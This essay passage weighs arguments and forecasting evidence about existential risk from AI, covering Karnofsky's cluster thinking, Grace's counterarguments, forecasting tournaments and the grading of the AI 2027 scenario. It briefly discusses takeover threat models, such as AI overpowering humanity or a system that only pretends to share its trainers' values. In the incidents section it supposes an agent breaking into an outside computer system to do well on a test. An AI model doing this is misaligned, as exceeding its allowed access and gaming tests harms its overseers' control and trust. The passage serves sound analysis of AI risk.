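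The first premise is only partly true. The chain argument is an inside view, but someone can also worry about AI because of an outside view, such as what specialists think. The wiki of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, describes a large survey of machine learning researchers. The median respondent seemed to give human-level AI a 5% to 10% chance of causing human extinction, which few people would find reassuring.

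### Little weight is not disbelief

Karnofsky also wrote that cluster thinking does not automatically turn speculative probabilities into very low ones. Suppose one argument implies an 80% risk of catastrophe, while a person's other perspectives imply 2%. If they find the argument shaky and give it a tenth of the weight, the weighted average is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 2%, or about 10%.

Whether a cluster thinker ends up an optimist therefore depends largely on the other perspectives, and on how well they support that 2%.

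The critic could reply that cluster thinking is a way of choosing actions, so the bias may affect what people do even if it doesn't affect what they believe. Someone could put the risk at 10% and still spend nothing on reducing it, because every plan looks uncertain. This version of the charge is harder to answer, because believing in a danger doesn't reduce it if nobody acts. It resembles Wiblin's objection that cluster thinking fails in the cases that matter most.

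Karnofsky's conduct in 2012 gives the critic some support. He declined to recommend the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), although he considered reducing the risk of global catastrophes a relatively promising cause. He suggested that donors who cared about it put money aside for better organisations, which in practice meant delaying their donations.

### How many reassuring perspectives are there?

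Someone might give five reasons to expect no catastrophe: no technology has wiped out humanity, past predictions of disaster have failed, conventional wisdom is that life will go on, investors plan for a normal future, and most experts seem calm.

These reasons overlap, because investors, experts and the general public all know the same history. Conventional wisdom may also influence the investors and experts. Suppose a person starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and each reason alone would halve the odds. Under the earlier formula for correlated evidence, the person's final estimate depends heavily on how much the reasons overlap.

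| Relation between the five reasons | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 7% |
| All repeat one reason | 11% |

Even the shared reason may be weak. Nobody has built an AI system capable of overpowering humanity, so there would have been no such catastrophe by now whether these systems will be safe or deadly. The absence of a catastrophe so far therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes it almost no evidence about what will happen once they exist.

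The record of failed predictions is better evidence. If people often predict disaster from new developments and are usually wrong, the next such prediction should start with a lower probability. But the record can't show where a particular argument goes wrong.

### Sixteen objections to one chain

Katja Grace of AI Impacts looked for such errors in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She divided the case for existential risk into three steps: superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals, those goals are likely to be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and such systems would take control of the future, either rapidly or by gradually accumulating power. She then raised 16 objections.

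She disputed the first step, arguing that a system can pursue a goal without taking every opportunity to achieve it. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees, while an extreme version might build a mining empire to do so. If extreme systems are hard to use without causing damage, customers have a reason to prefer milder ones.

Several objections to the second step concern how closely AI will share human values. Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component could ruin the future. For example, a system that lacked the human dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace answered that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose.

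This is good evidence that machine learning can capture a complicated pattern, but weaker evidence that a system will act on the values it has learned. Grace accepted that if training produced a system that only pretended to share its trainers' values, its real goals could be almost anything.

Grace objected to the third step on the grounds that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A system somewhat cleverer than one person should therefore not be expected to outdo a whole society. She allowed that a large enough collection of AI systems probably could.

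None of these objections is decisive alone, but together they can make the argument look very weak. Suppose ten independent objections each have a 20% chance of refuting a step the argument needs. The probability that the argument survives all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With 16 such objections, it falls to about 3%.

Weak objections therefore undermine a chain of reasoning much more than they undermine a set of converging arguments, such as Sinick's six about university degrees, all of which a sceptic had to defeat.

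However, Grace's objections are far from independent. One is that AI values may differ only slightly from human ones, and another is that slight differences may be harmless. These are two parts of one objection, that the actual difference may be smaller than the largest harmless one. Her point that employers may not trust AI systems also builds on two earlier objections, which suggest that such systems may be only slightly more capable than people with good AI tools.

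Some objections could also be correct without refuting the step they target. Grace doubted that AI would improve itself rapidly, but slow improvement could still lead to a gradual loss of control. If the objections had a 60% chance of ruling out a rapid loss of control and an independent 40% chance of ruling out a gradual one, they would have only a 24% chance of ruling out both.

The next table shows how overlap and other causes of catastrophe affect the risk. It assumes ten objections, each with a 20% chance of succeeding, and a 90% chance of catastrophe if the argument survives. The last two columns use different chances of catastrophe if the argument fails.

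| How the objections are related | Argument survives | Risk, if 1% when the argument fails | Risk, if 10% when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent doubts | 11% | 11% | 19% |
| Three independent doubts, each repeated | 51% | 47% | 51% |
| One doubt, repeated ten times | 80% | 72% | 74% |

Ten independent doubts still leave an 11% chance of catastrophe, which is hardly comforting. The same arithmetic applies to reassuring arguments that depend on several steps. Someone may argue that developers will notice dangerous behaviour, understand it, correct it, and persuade their competitors to wait. Ten independent objections of the same strength would also leave that argument with an 11% chance of holding up.

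Grace's last objection is to the argument as a whole, which she rewrote with corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do far more than any individual, yet people do not generally expect them to end civilisation. This comparison is better evidence against the argument than the fact that humanity has survived, because corporations already have many of the features that the argument treats as dangerous.

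A defender can reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them from inside. Grace answered that the argument about AI then has to include this difference and can't rest on goals and power alone. Her objection therefore requires the argument to establish more, but doesn't refute it.

After weighing all 16 objections, Grace still considered existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, although she didn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. She also compared the possible outcome to the "population bomb", where a compelling abstract argument that population growth would bring disaster didn't match what happened.

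### Ten arguments for concern

Converging arguments can also support the view that AI is dangerous. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) presents each argument with some replies.

| Argument | How it supports concern | A reply |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI systems with harmful goals gain control. | Their goals may not be harmful. |
| Second species | Humans dominate animals through superior abilities, and AI will surpass humans. | Human dominance may come from shared culture. |
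| Loss of control via inferiority | People leave most decisions to AI because it decides better. | People already use superior software without losing power. |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to choose. | AI may help people take part faster. |
| Human non-alignment | AI lets some people create a future that others find catastrophic. | So might anything that gives people power. |
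| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up other dangerous technologies and spreads access to them. | People may not use them, or they may not be feasible soon. |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand the systems they build. | People have long used biological products that they did not understand. |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that harms everyone. | Its effect on competition is unclear. |
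| Large impacts | Large changes tend to bring large risks. | Electricity has large effects too. |
| Expert opinion | Median estimates of the risk in relevant groups often range from 0.4% to 5%. | These groups have no proven skill at such forecasts. |

A sceptic can't refute every argument on this list by rejecting a single step. The arguments from human non-alignment and catastrophic tools, for example, do not require AI to have bad goals of its own, so Grace's objections about AI values don't apply to them. These two arguments also make it harder to set the risk close to zero when the original argument fails.

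But adding up the ten arguments can exaggerate the danger, just as adding up five reassurances can understate it. AI Impacts warns in a footnote that the arguments often do not use independent evidence or describe independent scenarios. Suppose a person starts by giving the danger a 1% probability and assigns each argument a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Ten independent arguments would raise the probability to 37%. If the ten overlapped so much that they amounted to only three independent arguments, it would rise to about 3%.

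Readers of the LessWrong version of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* ran into this problem when they discussed how to rate the arguments. One commenter proposed asking what probability of catastrophe each argument would justify if it were the only one a person had seen, rather than asking for likelihood ratios, which are not independent. The answers would show which arguments people find strong, but multiplying them would not give an overall probability.

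The same readers disagreed about expert opinion, and at least one was surprised that it ranked as the least compelling argument. A critic replied that five years earlier someone could have cited a near-consensus of experts against the risk, and that experts' forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive had shifted by 20 years when the question was worded slightly differently. These are good reasons to give surveys limited weight, but they apply equally to the period when expert opinion was reassuring. A cluster thinker who relied on experts then should not dismiss them now just because their answers have changed.

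In *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an AI researcher replies to the list that the risk is real but far enough away that work on both capabilities and safety should continue. This is mainly a claim about timing, and a distant catastrophe can still be likely, so a critic of the list need not be an optimist in the sense used here.

### Incidents as evidence

AI laboratories and METR reported incidents involving AI agents in 2026. Such incidents can add evidence to an argument that once rested on theory alone, but each bears on some links in the argument more than others. Suppose an agent breaks into an outside computer system to do well on a test. That would support the claim that agents can pursue an objective in ways their makers didn't intend, and show that a particular safeguard had failed. If staff then shut the agent down easily, the incident would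 provide little evidence about whether AI could overpower humanity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an incident has a 90% chance of happening if AI is on course for catastrophe and a 60% chance if people will correct the problem in time. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a person who thought catastrophe was 10% likely should move to about 14% after seeing the incident.

Several incidents may be weaker evidence than they appear, because incidents that involve similar models and badly designed tests may have one cause. Laboratories also choose what to investigate and publish, so a rise in reports could be due to better monitoring. A cluster thinker should give more weight to similar behaviour found by different investigators in different settings.

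Such incidents also weaken the reassuring perspectives. Someone who was optimistic because AI agents had never behaved in harmful, unintended ways would have to give up that reason. They could still say that no such incident had threatened humanity, but this is a narrower reassurance, and it depends on people containing the next incident as well.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind?

Karnofsky's own views are a test of the charge, because he described cluster thinking and also changed his mind about AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that the institute's scenario was more specific and conjunctive than it first appeared. For instance, less general AI tools might transform the world before general AI arrived and make the institute's theories irrelevant.

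He also thought the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, but the user decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky expected that advanced AI could work in the same way, presenting plans without carrying them out. This was a reassuring inside view, but there was little direct evidence for it because the systems did not yet exist.

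Karnofsky gave the institute's argument little weight, but he also expected its proposed solution to fail if anyone tried it. He imagined the institute designing a vastly superhuman AI agent to be "Friendly", having 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the design, and then activating it. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that this would end as badly as activating an AI built without such care. He also put the chance that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant at more than 90%.

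Four years later, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarized how Karnofsky's views had changed, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gave a fuller account. He had first encountered the institute's ideas in 2007 and thought they deserved more attention, but felt unqualified to judge them. He thought the most important evidence was that few people with relevant expertise endorsed them. He assumed that experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to engage.

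After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. He began to suspect that many researchers had no specific reasons to dismiss AI risk, but were uninterested in it or afraid of seeming unserious. In June 2014, the month he published his post on cluster thinking, he wrote that his best guess was that people were neglecting a cause where action might help. He hoped to make it a priority.

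Karnofsky had skimmed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before publication and thought its message was much like the institute's, only clearer. He expected AI researchers to ignore or condemn it. Instead it received much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher using anything like his tool argument. After a conference on the subject in early 2015, he concluded that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist.

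Karnofsky was moved most by learning that a reassuring perspective provided less evidence than he had thought. If experts would stay silent 90% of the time when they had good counterarguments, and 80% of the time when they had never examined the question, their silence would favour the first explanation by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Karnofsky came to believe that no academic field specialised in these risks, so the experts whose verdict he had been waiting for did not exist.

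His reassuring inside view also weakened as he learned more about deep learning, which trains large networks on data, and reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding successful behaviour. These methods made effective agents seem easier to build than he had assumed, and transparent tools harder.

Karnofsky also became more willing to trust arguments that rest mainly on logic. He found that Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who pioneered utilitarianism, had supported the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women, and other positions that now seem far ahead of their time. He had expected Bentham to have reached many conclusions that now look foolish. Karnofsky acknowledged that there are many stories of intellectual planning and forecasting going wrong.

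These influences were not independent. Karnofsky wrote that changes in his views about AI, effective altruism and speculative projects had partly driven one another. He also shared a house with Beckstead, who had much closer ties to people in effective altruism. Karnofsky considered his changing social circle a minor factor, but moving to San Francisco may have affected several of the perspectives. The reaction of AI researchers to Bostrom's book is more persuasive, because it contradicted a prediction Karnofsky had made and came from people outside that circle.

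His history partly supports the charge of bias towards optimism. For about seven years, he gave AI risk little priority because he trusted outside views that he later found weak. He then decided to treat a lack of endorsements as weaker evidence, and to take simple arguments with surprising conclusions seriously until someone found a flaw. He became more concerned partly because he relaxed the habits that the critic blames for the bias.

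But he discovered the weakness by investigating the reassuring perspectives, which is also part of good cluster thinking. He still considered it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaw. His change of mind also doesn't prove that his earlier caution was wrong, because that depends partly on how dangerous AI really was. He admitted that his new views might be as flawed as the old ones.

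By 2021 Karnofsky was using several approaches to estimate when AI might transform society, including surveys of researchers, comparisons with the computing power of the brain, and the long-run history of economic growth. He concluded that this transformation would probably happen this century. Weighing these perspectives led him away from expecting life to continue as before. But his conclusion was about timing, so someone could accept it and still think a catastrophe unlikely.

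## What do forecasting records show about the two styles?

Forecasting records suggest that people who draw on many ideas predict political events better than people who apply one big idea to everything. The evidence about AI is thinner and doesn't clearly favour either style. Experts and skilled forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, while the forecasts in a detailed causal scenario for a time seemed too high.

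### Foxes and hedgehogs

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' predictions about politics and economics for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. For each question, experts saw three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed.

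Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether events happen as often as the forecaster expects, so about 70% of the outcomes given a 70% chance should occur. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate outcomes that occur from those that don't. Someone who always gave each of the three outcomes one chance in three would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination.

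The experts made about 28,000 predictions. According to Cato Unbound, an online magazine, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same.

Tetlock found a clearer difference when he divided the experts by how they thought, using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it to every subject, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand ideas and piece together sometimes conflicting information. Foxes are also more willing to change their minds and more likely to remember their mistakes. Collins notes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the foxes beat the hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination.

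Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' predictions explained only 20% of the variance in outcomes, while the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7%. These are the two extremes, so the gap between a typical fox and a typical hedgehog must be smaller.

Hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than in fields they knew less about. This may be because an expert with a favourite theory can use extra knowledge to find more support for it, which is close to Unnamed's worry about weak arguments.

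Foxes resemble the capable people Sinick described, so Tetlock's result supports his view. Hedgehogs are a looser match for sequence thinkers, who can build a new model for every question and revise it often, while a hedgehog keeps reusing one theory. Tetlock also did not assign experts to a style, so the foxes' advantage may come from admitting mistakes rather than from using many arguments.

Formal statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin. Relying on such a model is closer to sequence thinking than to how foxes reason. But statisticians fit these models to plentiful past data, which nobody has for AI catastrophes.

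### Combining many people's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, later measured how much combining forecasts helps. In 2022 it asked 169 people to make predictions on 172 questions, 38 of which now have known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median, or middle, forecast on each question improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. On a bell curve, an improvement of that size would lift an average forecaster above about 84% of the others.

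A simple identity explains much of the benefit. If accuracy is measured by squared error, then for the plain average of several forecasts

error of the average = average error of the forecasters − variance of their forecasts

Suppose three people give an event a 20%, 40% and 90% chance, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.01, which average 0.34. Their average forecast is 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25. The squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the members' average squared error, and it is smaller by a wider margin when the members disagree more. But the average forecast can do much worse than the best member, who here said 90%.

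The median has no such guarantee, but it works like Karnofsky's sandboxing. If the third person had said 99.9% instead of 90%, the median would still be 40%. This protects the group from one person's wild mistake, but it also stops the group from learning from one person who sees something the others missed.

The result is better evidence for consulting many people than for reasoning like a fox. A group of hedgehogs with different big ideas could produce a good median, even though each relied on a single argument. The combined forecasts still didn't beat an algorithm that extrapolated the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that they beat one that predicted no change.

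### Why politics may be a poor guide to AI

Political forecasters get frequent feedback because elections happen every few years, so those who pay attention can learn which considerations tend to matter. Nobody can use this kind of feedback to learn how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe.

Rules that predict more of the same also have an advantage on most questions. The institute says its simple algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't occur, or about quantities that change slowly. Such rules look excellent until something unprecedented happens, which they don't predict.

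For example, suppose an unprecedented disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. One forecaster gives the correct 1% every year, and another always gives 0%. Over 20 years, about the length of Tetlock's study, there is an 82% chance that no disaster happens, in which case the forecaster who said 0% gets the better score. The problem is worse for human extinction, because nobody would be left to mark the 0% forecast wrong.

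None of this is evidence that hedgehogs do better at forecasting unprecedented events. A long causal argument about AI also lacks feedback, and no comparable record supports Karnofsky's claim that sequence thinking is more useful in radically unfamiliar situations.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 forecasters were superforecasters and specialists in subjects relevant to existential risk, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They worked through four stages of discussion, and the institute rewarded them both for accuracy and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

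The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The two groups' views hardly converged, despite months of debate.

Three years later, the institute checked the near-term forecasts. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

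| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, but the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, the ratios between the columns would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But one development, such as language models improving faster than expected, could explain all four. In that case the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

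Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50.

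The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, in climate technology as well as in AI. The AI specialists may have understood AI better, or specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. There are only four AI questions, and their outcomes share a cause, so they can't show which explanation is right.

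The institute also compared people's short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. Trusting the most accurate forecasters therefore gives little guidance on whether to worry about extinction. But 38 questions give a noisy measure of individual skill, so there could still be a modest link.

### The panel's forecasts for 2026 and beyond

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders.

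In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a hard programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert appears to be "substantially underestimating" progress.

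A reader pointed out that the score came from 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. A system that could solve 14% of such problems would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but the true gain could be much smaller or larger than the measured gain.

By June 2026, the superforecasters expected faster AI progress than the experts on at least one measure, although in 2022 they had expected slower progress. When asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the median superforecaster answered 2028 and the median expert 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

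The experts' forecasts also imply a sharp slowdown. They expected the length of task that AI can do at this success rate to slightly more than double within the year, from 1.5 hours at the time of the survey to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. They expected a further rise of about the same proportion, to eight hours, to take until 2030. This pattern suggests that many of the experts expected the recent trend to continue for the next few months and then weaken, although medians from separate questions don't have to fit together exactly.

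Not every group has underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey whose respondents were roughly right about benchmarks. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they underestimated revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. People who choose to answer such a survey may follow AI more closely than others, so their success doesn't offset the panel's mistake.

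### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the closest thing to a public test of a long causal argument about AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. It describes a scenario for the next few years in which AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and progress speeds up until superintelligence arrives in 2027.

*AI 2027* tells a story so specific that its writers knew it was unlikely to come true in full. In a 2026 AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of the writers, said that vague claims are more likely to be true but that working through the details is still valuable. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander describes the story as something like an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means that most of the writers thought events would probably move more slowly. He also says that the lead writer, Daniel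 Kokotajlo, had been right about a great deal in his 2021 scenario for the following five years, but Alexander is not a neutral judge because he helped write *AI 2027*.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the story with events.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
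| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The writers judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, but estimated that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, the scenario's final acceleration would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

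The 65% comes from averaging the predictions within each category and then combining the categories. The plain average over all 15 predictions was higher, at 75%, because seven of them were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. Grouping related predictions makes sense for the same reason that overlapping arguments shouldn't each count in full.

A forecast's grade also depends on which version of the forecast the grader uses. The length of programming task that AI could complete was growing at 66% of the speed shown on a graph the forecasters had published. That graph contained an error, and growth was slightly ahead of a trajectory that better represented their model.

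The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that in August 2026 the writers graded themselves again and estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Part of the improvement may come from dropping older predictions, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025, where SWE-bench had been a clear miss. The writers thought their account of coding automation in early 2026 had held up very well. But China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the story described, and a survey measure of public attention to AI had shown no increase, which they called their biggest error.

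In November, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if the estimate is right, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the related figure for how much AI sped up software research had been well behind schedule. The scenario had looked too fast on most measures early in the year, but by November, based on one report about one company, it looked too slow on the measure that matters most to its argument.

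The writers' own forecasts moved sharply. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. A forecast that one report can move this far in either direction isn't robust in Karnofsky's sense.

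### Adjusting a causal model

The scenario's writers also mixed the two styles, which gives a small test of whether caution helps. Their original model implied that AI would match the best human programmers in December 2028. Lifland moved his own forecast to 2030 because the model might be wrong in ways nobody had thought of. In August 2026 he was glad he had, since 2030 looked more accurate than 2028. Three months later, he expected a more advanced milestone in 2027, so the adjustment now appeared to have gone in the wrong direction.

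In August, Kokotajlo used three converging arguments to estimate when AI would replace human programmers. He extrapolated task length, programmers' speed and company revenue, and became more confident because all three gave similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs to each method himself, and all three used the same underlying model of AI progress. He and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The methods' agreement is some evidence for the dates, but much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters.

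An earlier causal model underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, and then when people could afford it. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's retrospective on the model. He found that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve about 3.7-fold at the first rate and about 243-fold at the second.

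Cotra had based the 30% mainly on a study of an image-recognition task that was already easy, and progress turned out to be much faster on hard tasks. She had said this was the number she was least sure of. Her case supports Karnofsky's warning that one bad number can ruin a long calculation. It doesn't support his expectation that corrections usually make unusual conclusions look less likely, because this correction made transformative AI look closer.

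### Groups are only rough stand-ins for styles

Superforecasters are identified by their accuracy and specialists by their knowledge of a subject. Members of either group may use a chain argument, converging arguments or both. The two groups switched positions on AI between 2022 and 2026, which would be strange if each represented a fixed way of reasoning. Even the causally detailed *AI 2027* drew on measured trends as well as a theory of how AI research would speed up.

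No published study seems to classify AI forecasters by reasoning style and compare their accuracy. Murphy and colleagues came closest when they analysed 1.7 million words that panel members wrote to explain their forecasts. But they looked for the mechanisms behind forecasts of fast and slow progress, which don't show whether a forecaster relied on one argument or many. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to continue the panel through 2028 and to study "schools of thought" among its members.

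Those written explanations could support a better test. Researchers who didn't know the outcomes could count how many separate considerations each person used and note whether the forecast depended on all of them being true. They could then compare the accuracy of people with similar expertise who reasoned differently. Without such a comparison, the panel's underestimates could reflect too little knowledge of AI, too much trust in the past or a reluctance to give surprising answers, all of which can occur with either style.

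### Could evidence by 2030 settle the disagreement?

Forecasts about the speed of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts about catastrophe. A commenter on the first grading of *AI 2027* noted that the graders could score benchmarks and revenue, but that nobody can yet score a claim that an AI system has safe goals. A forecaster who predicts every benchmark correctly could still be wrong about whether people will keep control of AI.

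Being wrong about how fast AI will progress can still affect an estimate of risk. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance that AI able to overpower humanity will exist by 2100, and a 10% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe by that date. Their estimate of the risk is then 0.5%. If they see faster progress than they expected and raise the 5% to 80%, their estimate becomes 8%. But someone who already expected such AI by 2100 and thought people would control it could learn of the same progress and barely change their estimate.

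Some sceptics seem to disagree partly about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people concerned about AI risk and sceptics to find out what evidence would bring their views closer. In this adversarial collaboration, the two sides worked together to identify the source of their disagreement. The concerned participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Rosenberg (2025) revisited the limits of this kind of collaboration in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

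Neither side changed its view much during the project. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most, but they did not expect any single one they found to settle the disagreement. By their own estimates, the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about one point.

A single question can have little effect because people's current estimates already take the likely answer into account. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 20% and thinks that AI systems have an 80% chance of showing some dangerous ability by 2030. They might raise their estimate to 22% if the ability appears and lower it to 12% if it doesn't. Only the answer they consider unlikely would change their view much. People may also react differently in 2030 than they now expect.

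Several results together could shift a sceptic's forecast more than one result could. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.12% has odds of about 1 to 832, so reaching 20% would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 200. Ten independent findings with a ratio of 1.7 each would be enough. But the sceptic would have to accept those ratios, and findings about similar AI systems would probably not be independent.
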